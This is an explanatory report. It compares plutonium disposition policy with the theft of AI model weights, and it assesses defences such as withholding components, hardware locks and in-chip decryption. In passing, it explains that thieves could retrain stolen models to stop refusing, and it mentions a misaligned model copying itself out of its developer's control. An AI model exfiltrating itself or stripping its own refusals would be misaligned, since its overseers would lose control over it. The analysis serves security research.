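Burial is less effective at stopping the state that owns the plutonium from reusing it. The American government could reopen the mine, recover the plutonium and use it in existing weapon designs. The panel rated the isotopic mix as moderately important against this threat, because plutonium whose mix had been changed in a reactor would probably require design changes and new nuclear tests. It also regarded putting plutonium in a hard-to-reverse form as evidence that a country meant to keep its arms reductions, and burying weapons-grade plutonium is weaker evidence.

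Dilution and burial are therefore probably good enough against theft, if the drums are well guarded and buried quickly. The critics have a stronger point on disarmament, because a country could dig up its buried plutonium and recover it, whereas a reactor changes the plutonium permanently.

### The end of the agreement with Russia

Russia objected to dilution for that reason. The agreement allowed a change of method only if both governments approved, and in April 2016 President Putin complained that the United States could recover the plutonium and put it back into weapons. He suspended the agreement that October. His conditions for resuming it included an end to American sanctions and a smaller NATO presence in eastern Europe, so the choice of method was probably not his main reason for suspending it.

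In October 2025 the Russian parliament voted to withdraw from the agreement, and Putin signed the law. The agreement no longer obliges either country to dispose of its 34 tonnes of plutonium or to let inspectors confirm this, so the United States now decides for itself what to do with its share. The Academy had wanted the two programmes to move roughly in parallel, because it expected neither country to give up much plutonium while the other kept its own.

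### Offering the plutonium to companies

The Trump administration had changed that decision before Russia withdrew. In May 2025 the president ordered DOE to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium and to offer it as reactor fuel. The order made an exception for DOE's legal obligations to South Carolina (Department of Energy, 2026). Under a 2020 settlement, DOE must remove 9.5 tonnes of plutonium from the state by 2037.

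Under the new scheme, the Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program, DOE chose five companies for detailed negotiations in May 2026: Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. DOE announced that talks had begun on 27 May, but being chosen did not yet entitle a company to any plutonium. ExchangeMonitor's *Groups demand NEPA review of plan to provide surplus plutonium* (2026) gives the amount on offer as 19.7 tonnes.

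The government mainly argues that surplus plutonium, a costly liability, could become an asset. DOE says the companies will pay to design, build, run and dismantle their own processing plants, and that the programme will attract private investment. Companies developing new reactors also need fuel soon. Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, told CNN that plutonium could serve as a "bridge fuel" until other supplies grow (Nilsen, *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*).

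The scarcity of HALEU makes this argument stronger than it was in 1994, when the alternative was cheap ordinary LEU. If a kilogram of plutonium replaces roughly a kilogram of uranium-235, then 19.7 tonnes could replace about 100 tonnes of HALEU enriched to 19.75 per cent. That is nearly five times what DOE hopes to supply to reactor developers by the end of 2028. At the $17 million a tonne that DOE would pay Centrus under its purchase option, that much HALEU would cost about $1.7 billion. But this figure doesn't subtract the cost of building a plutonium fuel factory, which can quickly exceed the value of the fuel, as the MOX plant showed.

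Critics object first that the plutonium could be stolen. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Don Beyer and John Garamendi wrote that transferring weapons-usable plutonium to private industry would increase the risk that terrorists or hostile states obtain it. Daniel Speyer, a nuclear engineer at New York University, doubts that start-ups could store it properly (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). DOE replies that each company must submit plans for security and accounting, and that independent overseers will monitor the material continuously.

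The amount of material involved partly supports the objection. The plutonium DOE is offering companies amounts to nearly three times all the material the NNSA's worldwide removal programme has dealt with since 1996. Category I, the strictest level of protection, starts at 2 kg of plutonium, so practically every plant that handled the material in bulk would need it. More sites and more transport would also go against the 1994 committee's advice. If thieves prefer the weakest site, as Bunn argues, the risk would depend largely on the least careful company.

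The three lawmakers also argued that the United States cannot easily discourage other countries from using plutonium in civilian reactors while using it in its own. The 1994 committee had anticipated this problem and thought that burning weapons plutonium once, without reprocessing the spent fuel, need not imply support for plutonium fuel in general, as long as the government explained the difference. The difference is harder to explain now because the 2025 order also promotes reprocessing.

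The fuel may also have no reactor ready to use it. Kovac reports that no operating American reactor is built for plutonium fuel. Most existing reactors could in principle burn some MOX, and the Catawba test shows that at least one American reactor could, but the programme is aimed mainly at new designs. If those reactors are late, separated plutonium could spend years in company storage, when under the old plan it would have been moving underground.

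If the reactors do work, the final form could improve on diluted plutonium by containing fission products and an isotopic mix less convenient for weapons, but it would not automatically meet the spent fuel standard. Oklo is developing a fast reactor, a type whose fuel typically contains 10 per cent plutonium or more. The 2000 panel marked down ordinary MOX for containing 2 to 3 per cent, so used fast-reactor fuel would do considerably worse on dilution. Reprocessing the fuel would also separate the plutonium again. Considering theft alone, the programme therefore increases risk in the near term for a final form that may not be much safer than diluted plutonium.

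The legal challenge is about how DOE made the decision. On 8 September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to DOE and the NNSA on behalf of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, Savannah River Site Watch and its director, and a resident who lives near the site. The law project argues that the National Environmental Policy Act requires a new public review before the government changes a programme that dates from the 1990s. The groups also object to DOE's decision in March to restart HB-Line, a plutonium processing facility at H-Canyon, to support the programme. They point out that Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office.

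The demand letter gives the agencies 30 days to respond, and by early October the groups had not announced a lawsuit. The threat of one is credible because an earlier case brought by the same lawyers ended in a settlement that required the NNSA to carry out a nationwide review of its plans for making plutonium weapon cores. But the act only requires agencies to study the environmental consequences of a decision, so even if the groups sued and won, DOE could complete the review and still give the companies the plutonium.

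## What a thief gains from stolen AI model weights

A thief who copies the weights of an AI model has something much closer to a finished product than a thief who steals uranium or plutonium and still has to make a weapon from it. As with nuclear material, what he gains depends on who he is, what he wants to do and what else he can get hold of.

A language model is in effect an enormous formula that takes in text and calculates what should come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in the formula, and a leading model may have a trillion or more. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the output is good. Inference means running the finished model without changing the weights. Both use accelerators, processors that do many calculations at once, but training is far more expensive. *Securing AI Model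 Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. It estimates that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares accelerators to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. In that comparison, the weights are the enriched uranium, and a thief who gets them does not need a data centre to train the model.

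### Who would steal weights, and why

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. The third includes cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations. The fourth and fifth are mostly state operations, including the few that the most capable states make a top priority. The classes describe how well attackers can break in, but those who are better at breaking in also tend to be able to do more with the weights they steal. The better a developer guards its weights, the more likely a successful thief is to work for a state with its own data centres.

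Unlike a state with centrifuges to enrich its own uranium, a state that can train its own AI models still has a reason to steal. Stolen weights save it the cost of training and may be better than any it can train itself. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a theft might put an attacker years ahead.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* goes through the possible motives for theft. He calls the post hastily written and describes no actual thefts, so it is best read as a list of what a thief might gain.

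He doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few accelerators to match the original developer's prices, and the developer could respond by releasing something better. This is convincing for Russia but less so for a company that already runs data centres. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published figures for one day of its service in February 2025. Renting the accelerators would have cost $87,072, and the output was worth up to $562,027 at list prices, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. DeepSeek said its real revenue was substantially lower. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training, but a thief would avoid that cost. The bigger risk for such a company is that the developer recognises its own model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to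 respond in a telltale way to a secret passphrase, and then try the phrase on any suspicious service.

Stolen weights reveal the model's architecture, or the layout of the formula, but probably little about the training methods, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, treats those methods as a separate target. Weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with enough accelerators, data and engineers to use it. It is more like a centrifuge design than enriched uranium, and a criminal group could do little with it except sell it.

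Misuse is a stronger motive, because the thief doesn't have to beat anyone's price. Developers monitor how customers use their models and train them to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief runs his copy unmonitored and can train it to stop refusing. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses.

Banerjee guesses that another state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, though he thinks the real value may be much lower because a buyer could wait a few months for a free model of similar quality. He sees more value in unreleased models. In his hypothetical example, such a model makes AI research five times faster, and a state that stole it could use it to catch up. He also considers activists who would publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that copies itself out of its developer's control. He thinks activists are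 very unlikely to publish stolen weights, and that states are unlikely to as well, since doing so would expose the theft.

### What else the thief needs

RAND lists only computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture as requirements for misusing stolen weights. Nevo adds some understanding of machine learning, and calls all of this "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That is probably right for a state, but a criminal group could have more trouble. The table gives rough judgements of how much each requirement would hold back three kinds of thief.

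| Need | Criminal group | Company | Major state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture details | Badly, if the design is new and the code is missing | For weeks or months | For weeks or months |
| Inference software | Moderately: it gets less output from the same hardware | Briefly | Briefly |
| Accelerators | Hardly for private use; completely for a mass service | Hardly, if it runs data centres | Hardly for most uses |
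| Power | Hardly for private use | Hardly | Hardly |
| Skilled staff | Moderately | Hardly | Hardly |
| Further training | Hardly for removing refusals; completely for building a successor | Moderately for a successor | Moderately for a successor |

There is little evidence on whether a thief could use stolen weights without knowing the model's architecture. RAND says that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and that it is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer could memorise it. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one person points out that a weight file at least lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and probably gives them useful names. Another guesses that reconstructing the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how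 much of the design is new. He notes that getting Gemma, an open Google model, to work properly took a fair amount of effort even with a published description. Millions of person-years would make the weights useless to anyone, but that estimate assumes the thief took only the weights, and several people in the thread expect someone who can reach the weights to take the code as well.

Inference software affects how much output a thief can get from a model more than whether the model runs at all. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days of the release of an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Engineers at many companies work on the inference software for a popular open model, but a thief who stole a model with an unpublished design would have to do this work himself or accept slow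 and expensive output.

A thief would not need exceptional staff. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* refers to an individual with "a moderate amount of machine learning expertise", and a criminal group could hire such a person. A company would need to involve more people, any of whom might reveal the theft.

The hardware a thief needs for further training depends greatly on its purpose. Adjusting all of a model's weights typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to store corrections and running averages as well as the weights. For a trillion parameters that is 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. But a thief can change the model's behaviour by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, which needs little more memory than inference. Training a better successor would take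 the computing power, data and methods that the theft let him do without.

### The hardware for a trillion parameters

The weights of a model have to fit in the memory of the accelerators that run it. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes. The model also needs working memory for the conversations in progress, here assumed to be a fifth of the size of the weights. The number of accelerators for one copy is then:

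accelerators = 1,200 GB / memory per accelerator, rounded up

| Memory per accelerator | For the weights alone | With working memory |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GB (Nvidia H100 or H800) | 13 | 15 |
| 141 GB (Nvidia H200) | 8 | 9 |
| 192 GB (AMD MI300X) | 6 | 7 |
| 288 GB (AMD MI355X) | 4 | 5 |

Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so a thief with the oldest type would need two servers, or 16 accelerators. At $2 an hour each, the rent DeepSeek assumed, they would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. They would draw roughly 20 kilowatts, as much as three home car chargers. Storing each weight in half a byte would lower the model's quality somewhat but halve the memory needed, so one server would be enough.

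Some models are larger. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably has many trillions of parameters. A model with five trillion parameters would take ten of the older servers, at $1.4 million a year, which a well-funded criminal group could still afford.

Serving the public takes much more hardware. DeepSeek used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at the peak, each with eight H800s, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. That is 1,814 accelerators on average. They produced 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each reply, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, so the service was generating about 93,000 replies at once, on average. If the hardware needed grows in proportion to model size, the same service with a trillion parameters instead of DeepSeek's 671 billion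 would need about 2,700 accelerators on average and 3,300 at the peak, and around 4 megawatts of power before cooling. This scaling is crude because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

On the same assumptions, the thief's 16 accelerators could generate about 550 replies at once. DeepSeek's efficiency depends on spreading the work over many servers, so a small installation would be less efficient. Even at a tenth of the efficiency, it could generate 55 replies at a time, or about 75 million words a day running continuously.

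A shortage of hardware therefore prevents uses that require running the model at large scale. A criminal group could not run a popular chatbot or thousands of research agents, or read a whole country's messages. Reading 2,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would mean processing 200 billion tokens daily, a third of what DeepSeek's service took in, and would need roughly a thousand accelerators. A major state or a large technology company could do any of this, although using so many accelerators for stolen weights would leave fewer for its own models.

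The need for hardware does much less to prevent uses in which a few good answers are enough, such as help with a weapon or a computer attack. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which would pay for about 31 hours on the thief's 16 accelerators. Reselling or publishing the weights requires no accelerators.

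### How long a stolen model keeps its value

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the Firefox attacks did not require a theft. A model is worth stealing only while it can do something that open models can't. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

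The thief's lead over someone who simply waits for a free model can be put as:

lead = lag of open models + time between theft and public release − time to get the stolen copy running

If a thief steals a model on the day of its release and takes a month to get it running, his lead is three months. If he steals it three months before release, his lead is six months. If the model is already on public sale, he gains little in ordinary ability because he could have bought access, but he does gain freedom from monitoring and refusals.

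The four-month lag is an average, and it may not keep shrinking. Epoch AI estimated about three months in October 2025. Open models lag further behind in computer attacks, which matter more for misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models. Epoch AI had estimated it at 6 to 7 months in October 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found the best open model of the summer significantly less capable at such attacks than the strongest closed American models. The difference may be smaller in ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

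The cost of training an equally good model also falls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $25 million two years later. A rival that can pay for its own training then has little reason to risk stealing the weights.

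The main exception is abilities that developers withhold from the public. A developer may keep a model for internal use or, if it is good at something dangerous, release it only with strict refusals to help with that. Open models may still catch up, but their developers could also remove the ability before release, in which case the stolen copy would keep its value much longer. Brundage also mentions models trained on very sensitive data, which outsiders may never be able to reproduce.

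Once anyone can download a model as dangerous as the stolen one, the theft adds little to the total risk. Nevo objects that the arrival of better models does not help if someone can already use the stolen one to do something terrible, and he is right that the thief's copy gets no less dangerous. Guarding weights therefore delays the danger, which is useful only if people use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software that the model could attack.

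A thief who stays inside a developer's network can avoid the loss of value by taking each new model as it appears. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which he says is thought to be the work of a Russian espionage group. The intruders had undetected access to American government departments and large companies for about 14 months, more than three times Epoch AI's average lag.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

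*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It groups them into works on the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these groups is about making stolen material less useful. Works that discuss controlling materials mostly compare uranium with computer chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. For theft, weights are a closer match to uranium than chips are, because weights are what the thief wants, but they are not scarce in the way that made uranium controllable.

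The works in her review also name differences that affect attractiveness. AI develops much faster than nuclear technology did. Uranium enriched to 93 per cent will be as useful to a thief in fifty years as it is now, but an attractiveness rating for a set of weights could be out of date within months. The number of accelerators needed to run one copy also falls with every increase in memory and every improvement in compression, whereas critical mass depends on physics. Private companies also dominate AI. Governments paid to dilute their own uranium, but an AI company that made its weights less useful might lose customers to a rival.

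Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The most important difference here is that a thief can copy weights without loss. He can use stolen weights, sell them several times and still have them, whereas he would have to choose between using and selling 50 kg of stolen HEU. Each buyer can also resell the weights, though, which should push the price down. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models, which spread easily once someone has released the weights.

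Because weights can be copied, the assumption in Bunn's model that each group has to acquire its own material also doesn't hold for them. If someone published stolen weights, the chance of acquisition, 0.20 in Bunn's example, would be close to 1 for everybody, and only a lack of the other things they need would still hold people back.

The owner may not notice the theft. A nuclear plant can weigh its material and find some missing, but a developer's files are all still there after a thief has copied them. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that national security experts knew of many state attacks that never became public. The size of the file gives some protection. Brundage proposes speed limits on the cables leaving a data centre, since few people need direct access to the weights. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second,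 and three months at one megabit a second. But a busy service sends out a lot of data anyway. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's ordinary output came to some 670 gigabytes a day, about the size of its model. The developer would therefore have to check what kind of data was leaving as well as limit the total.

Once model weights have been stolen, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Police who seize a disk of weights cannot know how many other copies exist, whereas seizing stolen uranium takes that uranium off the market. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. If a developer later finds a way to make its weights less useful to a thief, it can apply the method only to copies it still controls, and a single untreated copy could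 be duplicated for everyone who wants one.

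## Keeping back part of a model or tying it to hardware

A developer can make stolen weights worth less by keeping part of the model somewhere safer than the rest, or by making the weights work only on particular hardware. Researchers have developed both methods mainly for models on phones, cars and other devices, where the device's owner may be the thief. A developer could also use them in its own data centres, although an intruder there might be able to reach both parts of a divided model.

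### The cost of rebuilding the missing part

If a thief can repair an incomplete model with a day's training, keeping back the rest delays him by only a day, even if the model produces gibberish when he steals it. A method should therefore be judged on both what the thief can do with the part he has and how much it would take him to rebuild the rest.

Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, turn this test into definitions. They divide a model's weights Θ into a part Θ_C that stays on a trusted computer and an exposed part Θ_D, and they measure two things:

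η = |Θ_C| / |Θ|

κ = risk(original model) / risk(rebuilt model)

η is the share of the weights the owner withholds. Risk is a model's average error, so a κ close to 1 means the thief has rebuilt something nearly as good as the original. A good division has a small η and keeps κ low for every efficient method of rebuilding the model. Refael and colleagues suggest counting a method as efficient if it takes much less computing than training from scratch. They need a limit like this because a thief with enough computers can always ignore the stolen weights and train a model himself.

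A thief gains the training cost that the exposed part saves him. If a model cost $200 million to train and rebuilding the missing part takes 1 per cent of the original computing, the repair costs about $2 million and the theft still saves him $198 million. A $2 million repair might deter a small criminal group, but a state would hardly notice it. The saving would halve only if rebuilding the missing part took half the original computing.

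If the developer sells access to the model, the thief can also collect its answers and train his own copy to reproduce them, a technique called distillation. No way of dividing the weights prevents this. Refael and colleagues aim only to ensure that someone with the exposed weights can do no better than someone who can merely query the model.

### Hiding a few weights

NNSplitter, a method from 2023, searches for a model's most important weights by trial and reward and replaces them with random values. It stores the true values in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, put the hidden share at 0.002 per cent, or one weight in 50,000. Hiding so few weights suits a phone, whose TEE has little memory, but it leaves a thief with almost the whole model. Zheng and colleagues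 add that the altered weights stand out statistically, so a thief can find them and retrain only those.

In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried NNSplitter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with about 870 million weights in its main network, and hid 2,295 of them. This lowered the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its caption, from 0.267 to 0.187. Further training on just 1,000 images brought the score back to 0.267, so a thief could have recovered practically all of the lost quality.

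### Withholding the strongest components

SLIP withholds a little of every important weight matrix instead of a few single weights. A matrix is a table of numbers, and mathematicians can write any matrix W as a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a singular component, is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row of numbers vᵀ and by a factor σ, which gives the component's strength. The strongest components come first. In language models the strength falls off quickly, so the first few components matter far more than their size suggests. The ten strongest components of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix take only 81,920 numbers to store, or 0.5 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million entries.

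Refael and colleagues keep the strongest components on the trusted computer and expose the rest. They tested the language models GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. Removing fewer than ten components from certain matrices in a single block, one of the repeated sections that make up a model, ruined each model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from around 10 to thousands.

The two computers have to work together to run the model. For each divided layer with input a, they do the following:

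1. The trusted computer calculates W_C·a, using the components it withheld.
2. It adds random numbers r to the input and sends the sum a + r to the exposed computer.
3. The exposed computer multiplies by its own part of the matrix and returns W_D·(a + r).
4. The trusted computer subtracts W_D·r, which it worked out beforehand, and adds W_C·a. The result is exactly W·a, so the model loses no accuracy.

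Without the random mask, whoever controlled the exposed computer could record enough inputs and outputs to calculate the missing components. With a fresh mask each time, they see only random numbers. Refael and colleagues prove this and call SLIP "provably secure". But the proof assumes that the exposed weights give no real help with rebuilding the missing ones, which the researchers describe as a hypothesis backed by experiments. The proof therefore covers the messages between the computers, but not whether a thief could retrain the exposed part.

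The masks also add work for the trusted computer. Calculating W_D·r takes as much computation as calculating W_D·a, so the trusted computer must do in advance a multiplication as large as the one it hands over. In a simulation of a simplified Llama 2, the trusted computer did 1.5 per cent of the operations, but this figure appears to leave out that preparation. Sending data back and forth added 71 milliseconds to the 150 that the exposed computer needed, making each step about half as long again.

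Refael and colleagues tested whether Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights, could be rebuilt by training the exposed part for ten passes over Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 short instructions and answers. The model became easier to restore when they had withheld 0.6 per cent of the weights or less, but it resisted restoration when they had withheld between 2.5 and 8 per cent. For a model with a trillion weights, 2.5 per cent would be 25 billion, which would fit on a single accelerator that a developer could easily afford. However, Alpaca is a tiny training set, and a thief who had stolen a leading model would spend far more on repairing it.

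### LoREnc and the price of a repair

LoREnc, by Ahn and colleagues, uses the same mathematics without a second computer. It removes the four strongest components from each protected matrix and moves them into an adapter, a small add-on that fits a model to a particular task. It then takes the strongest components of the combined adapter as keys, stores them in the device's TEE and scrambles what is left. An authorised device adds together the damaged weights, the scrambled adapter and the keys to recover the original model with its adapter.

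LoREnc makes a stolen model useless without the keys until the thief repairs it. It raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B by almost 8,800 and that of GPT-2 by 120, and it cut Stable Diffusion's score to 0.118. It slowed processing on a smartphone by only 0.22 per cent, but that test covered only the middle section of the image generator because the phone had too little memory to run more.

Ahn and colleagues then tried to repair Stable Diffusion by further training. The table shows the share regained, calculated from their scores with 0.267 as full recovery.

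| Components removed per matrix | Score before repair | Score after 1,000 images | Score after 100,000 images | Share of the loss regained | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.249 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.231 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.220 | 66% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.187 | 41% | 28% |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the repaired model stays far below the original. Its score does, but the same results could encourage a thief. At the standard setting, one pass over 100,000 images regained three quarters of the lost score, and the score was still rising. Training the original had taken hundreds of millions of images. The model protected by NNSplitter recovered fully after 1,000 images but fell back to 0.251 after 100,000, so the training images may have held the scores down, and the real gap may be smaller than measured.

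Removing more components makes a repair harder but slows the phone noticeably. The right number also depends on the model. Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, still produced recognisable dogs and aeroplanes after LoREnc removed four components per matrix, and they disappeared only when it removed 16. Ahn and colleagues did not try to repair Llama 3, so its very high perplexity shows only that an unrepaired copy is useless.

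### Disguising every filter in an image network

Zheng and colleagues go further with ConvShatter, which alters all the weights in a protected layer. It is for convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The software subtracts a secret mixture of shared filters from each real one, adds decoys and shuffles the order. The TEE stores the information needed to undo these changes. An ordinary graphics processor does the heavy computation with the altered filters on masked images, and the TEE combines the results into the correct answer.

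All four small image networks tested kept their full accuracy. They ran at 71 per cent of the baseline system's speed, so each image took about 40 per cent longer. GroupCover, an earlier method with a similar aim, ran at 56 per cent of the baseline speed.

To measure security, Zheng and colleagues compared a thief who had the weights with an attacker who could only query the model. With unprotected weights, the thief's copy was 2.6 times as accurate as the other attacker's. With ConvShatter the ratio was 0.56, so the thief did worse with the disguised weights than the other attacker did without them. But a thief who noticed this could discard the weights and query the model instead, which would raise the ratio to 1.

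Even a ratio of 1 would be an excellent result, because the stolen weights would be worthless. But the evidence for it is weak. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract has a placeholder where the main saving should be. Zheng and colleagues also leave attention blocks, a central part of every leading language model, to future work.

### Locks that depend on the hardware

An owner can also leave the model complete but make it hard to run on unauthorized hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on other hardware, from hard locks, which stop it working there at all.

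Soft locks exploit the differences between accelerators. Some chips handle number formats that others lack, and some can skip over weights that are zero. The owner trains the model a little further so that it works in one setting and fails in another, by minimising:

loss = L_a + λ(ε − L_u)²

L_a is the model's error in the authorised setting and L_u its error in the unauthorised one. The owner chooses a high target error ε for unauthorised use, and λ sets how much that target counts. On one standard image test, a locked network was about 93 per cent accurate in the authorised setting and about 10 per cent accurate in the unauthorised one, no better than guessing. But when Clifford and colleagues tried to separate two 8-bit number formats, the lock barely worked and lowered the authorised user's accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

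A thief has several ways round a soft lock. He can imitate the missing feature in software, which roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. He would then need about twice as many accelerators to make up the lost speed, which would be little more than a nuisance for either a group with one or two servers or a state. He can also retrain the model. About five passes over the data restored most of the accuracy in some tests, but in others the model never fully recovered. In certain set-ups, adding random noise to the weights was enough to get round the lock. The simplest way is to rent the authorised type of accelerator. Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief cannot get it, which is doubtful for any chip on general sale.

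Hard locks turn a physical feature of the hardware into a key. Software measures the feature, encrypts the weights with the result, and repeats the measurement each time an authorised machine loads the model. In a test on a small image network, accuracy fell from 95.4 per cent to 10 per cent without the right key. The strength of the lock depends on how many different keys the feature can produce. One version counts the clock cycles that a graphics processor needs for a long series of additions, which gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys. At 1.3 seconds per guess, the time for the most complete form of encryption tested, a single processor could try them all in about 16 days. A thief could find the key much faster by trying only the values for processors that are on sale.

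A better key comes from the state of a chip's memory cells when it is switched on. Tiny manufacturing differences make this state vary from chip to chip, and it gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. But in an April 2025 poster with the same title as the paper, Clifford and colleagues note that the chips lack the necessary firmware support and that decryption time grows in proportion to model size. At the measured rate, a trillion parameters would take roughly eight hours of processor time, or five minutes spread over a hundred processors. The owner would need to decrypt the weights only when loading the model, but they then sit unprotected in memory. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security by itself.

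### An accelerator with a key

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps the weights scrambled even while the model runs. In an early block, it finds the neurons (single values passed through the network) that the model depends on most. It blends these with one another so that none stands out, then rearranges the weights that follow in a secret order. An accelerator that holds the key puts the values into the same order as it calculates, so that they line up with the weights.

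They tested this on four language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and every setting they tried made the models unusable without the key. A key of 7,168 bits added less than 0.1 per cent to the number of operations. All the tests ran on an ordinary workstation, so the overhead was not measured on a locked accelerator.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the key. The attacker could query a working copy and had two hours on a single graphics card. This was enough to put up to 86 per cent of the neurons back in place with the shortest keys, but no more than 38 per cent with the longest. Attackers who could not query a working copy did worse, which is encouraging for models that a developer keeps to itself, often the ones most worth stealing. But two hours on one card is very little computing, and a serious thief would have months and many more cards.

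Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power could do without the key by replacing the whole locked block through distillation. In one of their 8-billion-parameter models, that block contains about 134 million weights, or 1.7 per cent of the total. They argue that training around a wrong key can cost more than training from scratch, but they report no experiment to support this. Such an experiment would be more useful than a longer search for the key, because it would show how much the lock adds to the attacker's cost of getting a working model.

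### Decrypting weights inside the chip

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but the processor needs them decrypted to calculate, so their security depends heavily on where in the machine they are decrypted. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) demonstrates the problem on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices whose main processor and accelerator share one memory. Using only administrator rights, Naskar read out every weight of three running models.

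A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows this gap. It encrypts data in memory or blocks other software from reading it, and it can produce a signed statement of which chip and software are running. The owner's server checks this statement before sending the key. Of ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared in 2024, only Nvidia's H100 and H200 had a TEE. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial TEEs by tampering with the hardware or measuring its side effects. Software inside the TEE also has access to the unencrypted weights, so a bug in that software can leak them.

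Tessera is a design for devices like the Jetson, and it would leave no readable weights in the shared memory. It would work in four steps:

1. The owner encrypts the model and locks its key to one device and one application.
2. A protected part of the chip unlocks the key and passes it to a small decryption circuit beside the accelerator.
3. When the accelerator asks for weights, the circuit prepares the decryption while the data is still on its way from memory.
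4. The circuit decrypts the weights as they arrive and puts them in the accelerator's internal memory, which other parts of the machine cannot read.

The delay should be small because fetching data takes longer than preparing to decrypt it. On three machines, Naskar measured 39 to 72 nanoseconds for a fetch and 4 to 17 for the preparation. From this Naskar projects that the accelerator would receive weights at 98.4 per cent of full speed, though nobody has made the chip. The projection covers only small models, and the threat model leaves out attackers who open the chip or measure its power use.

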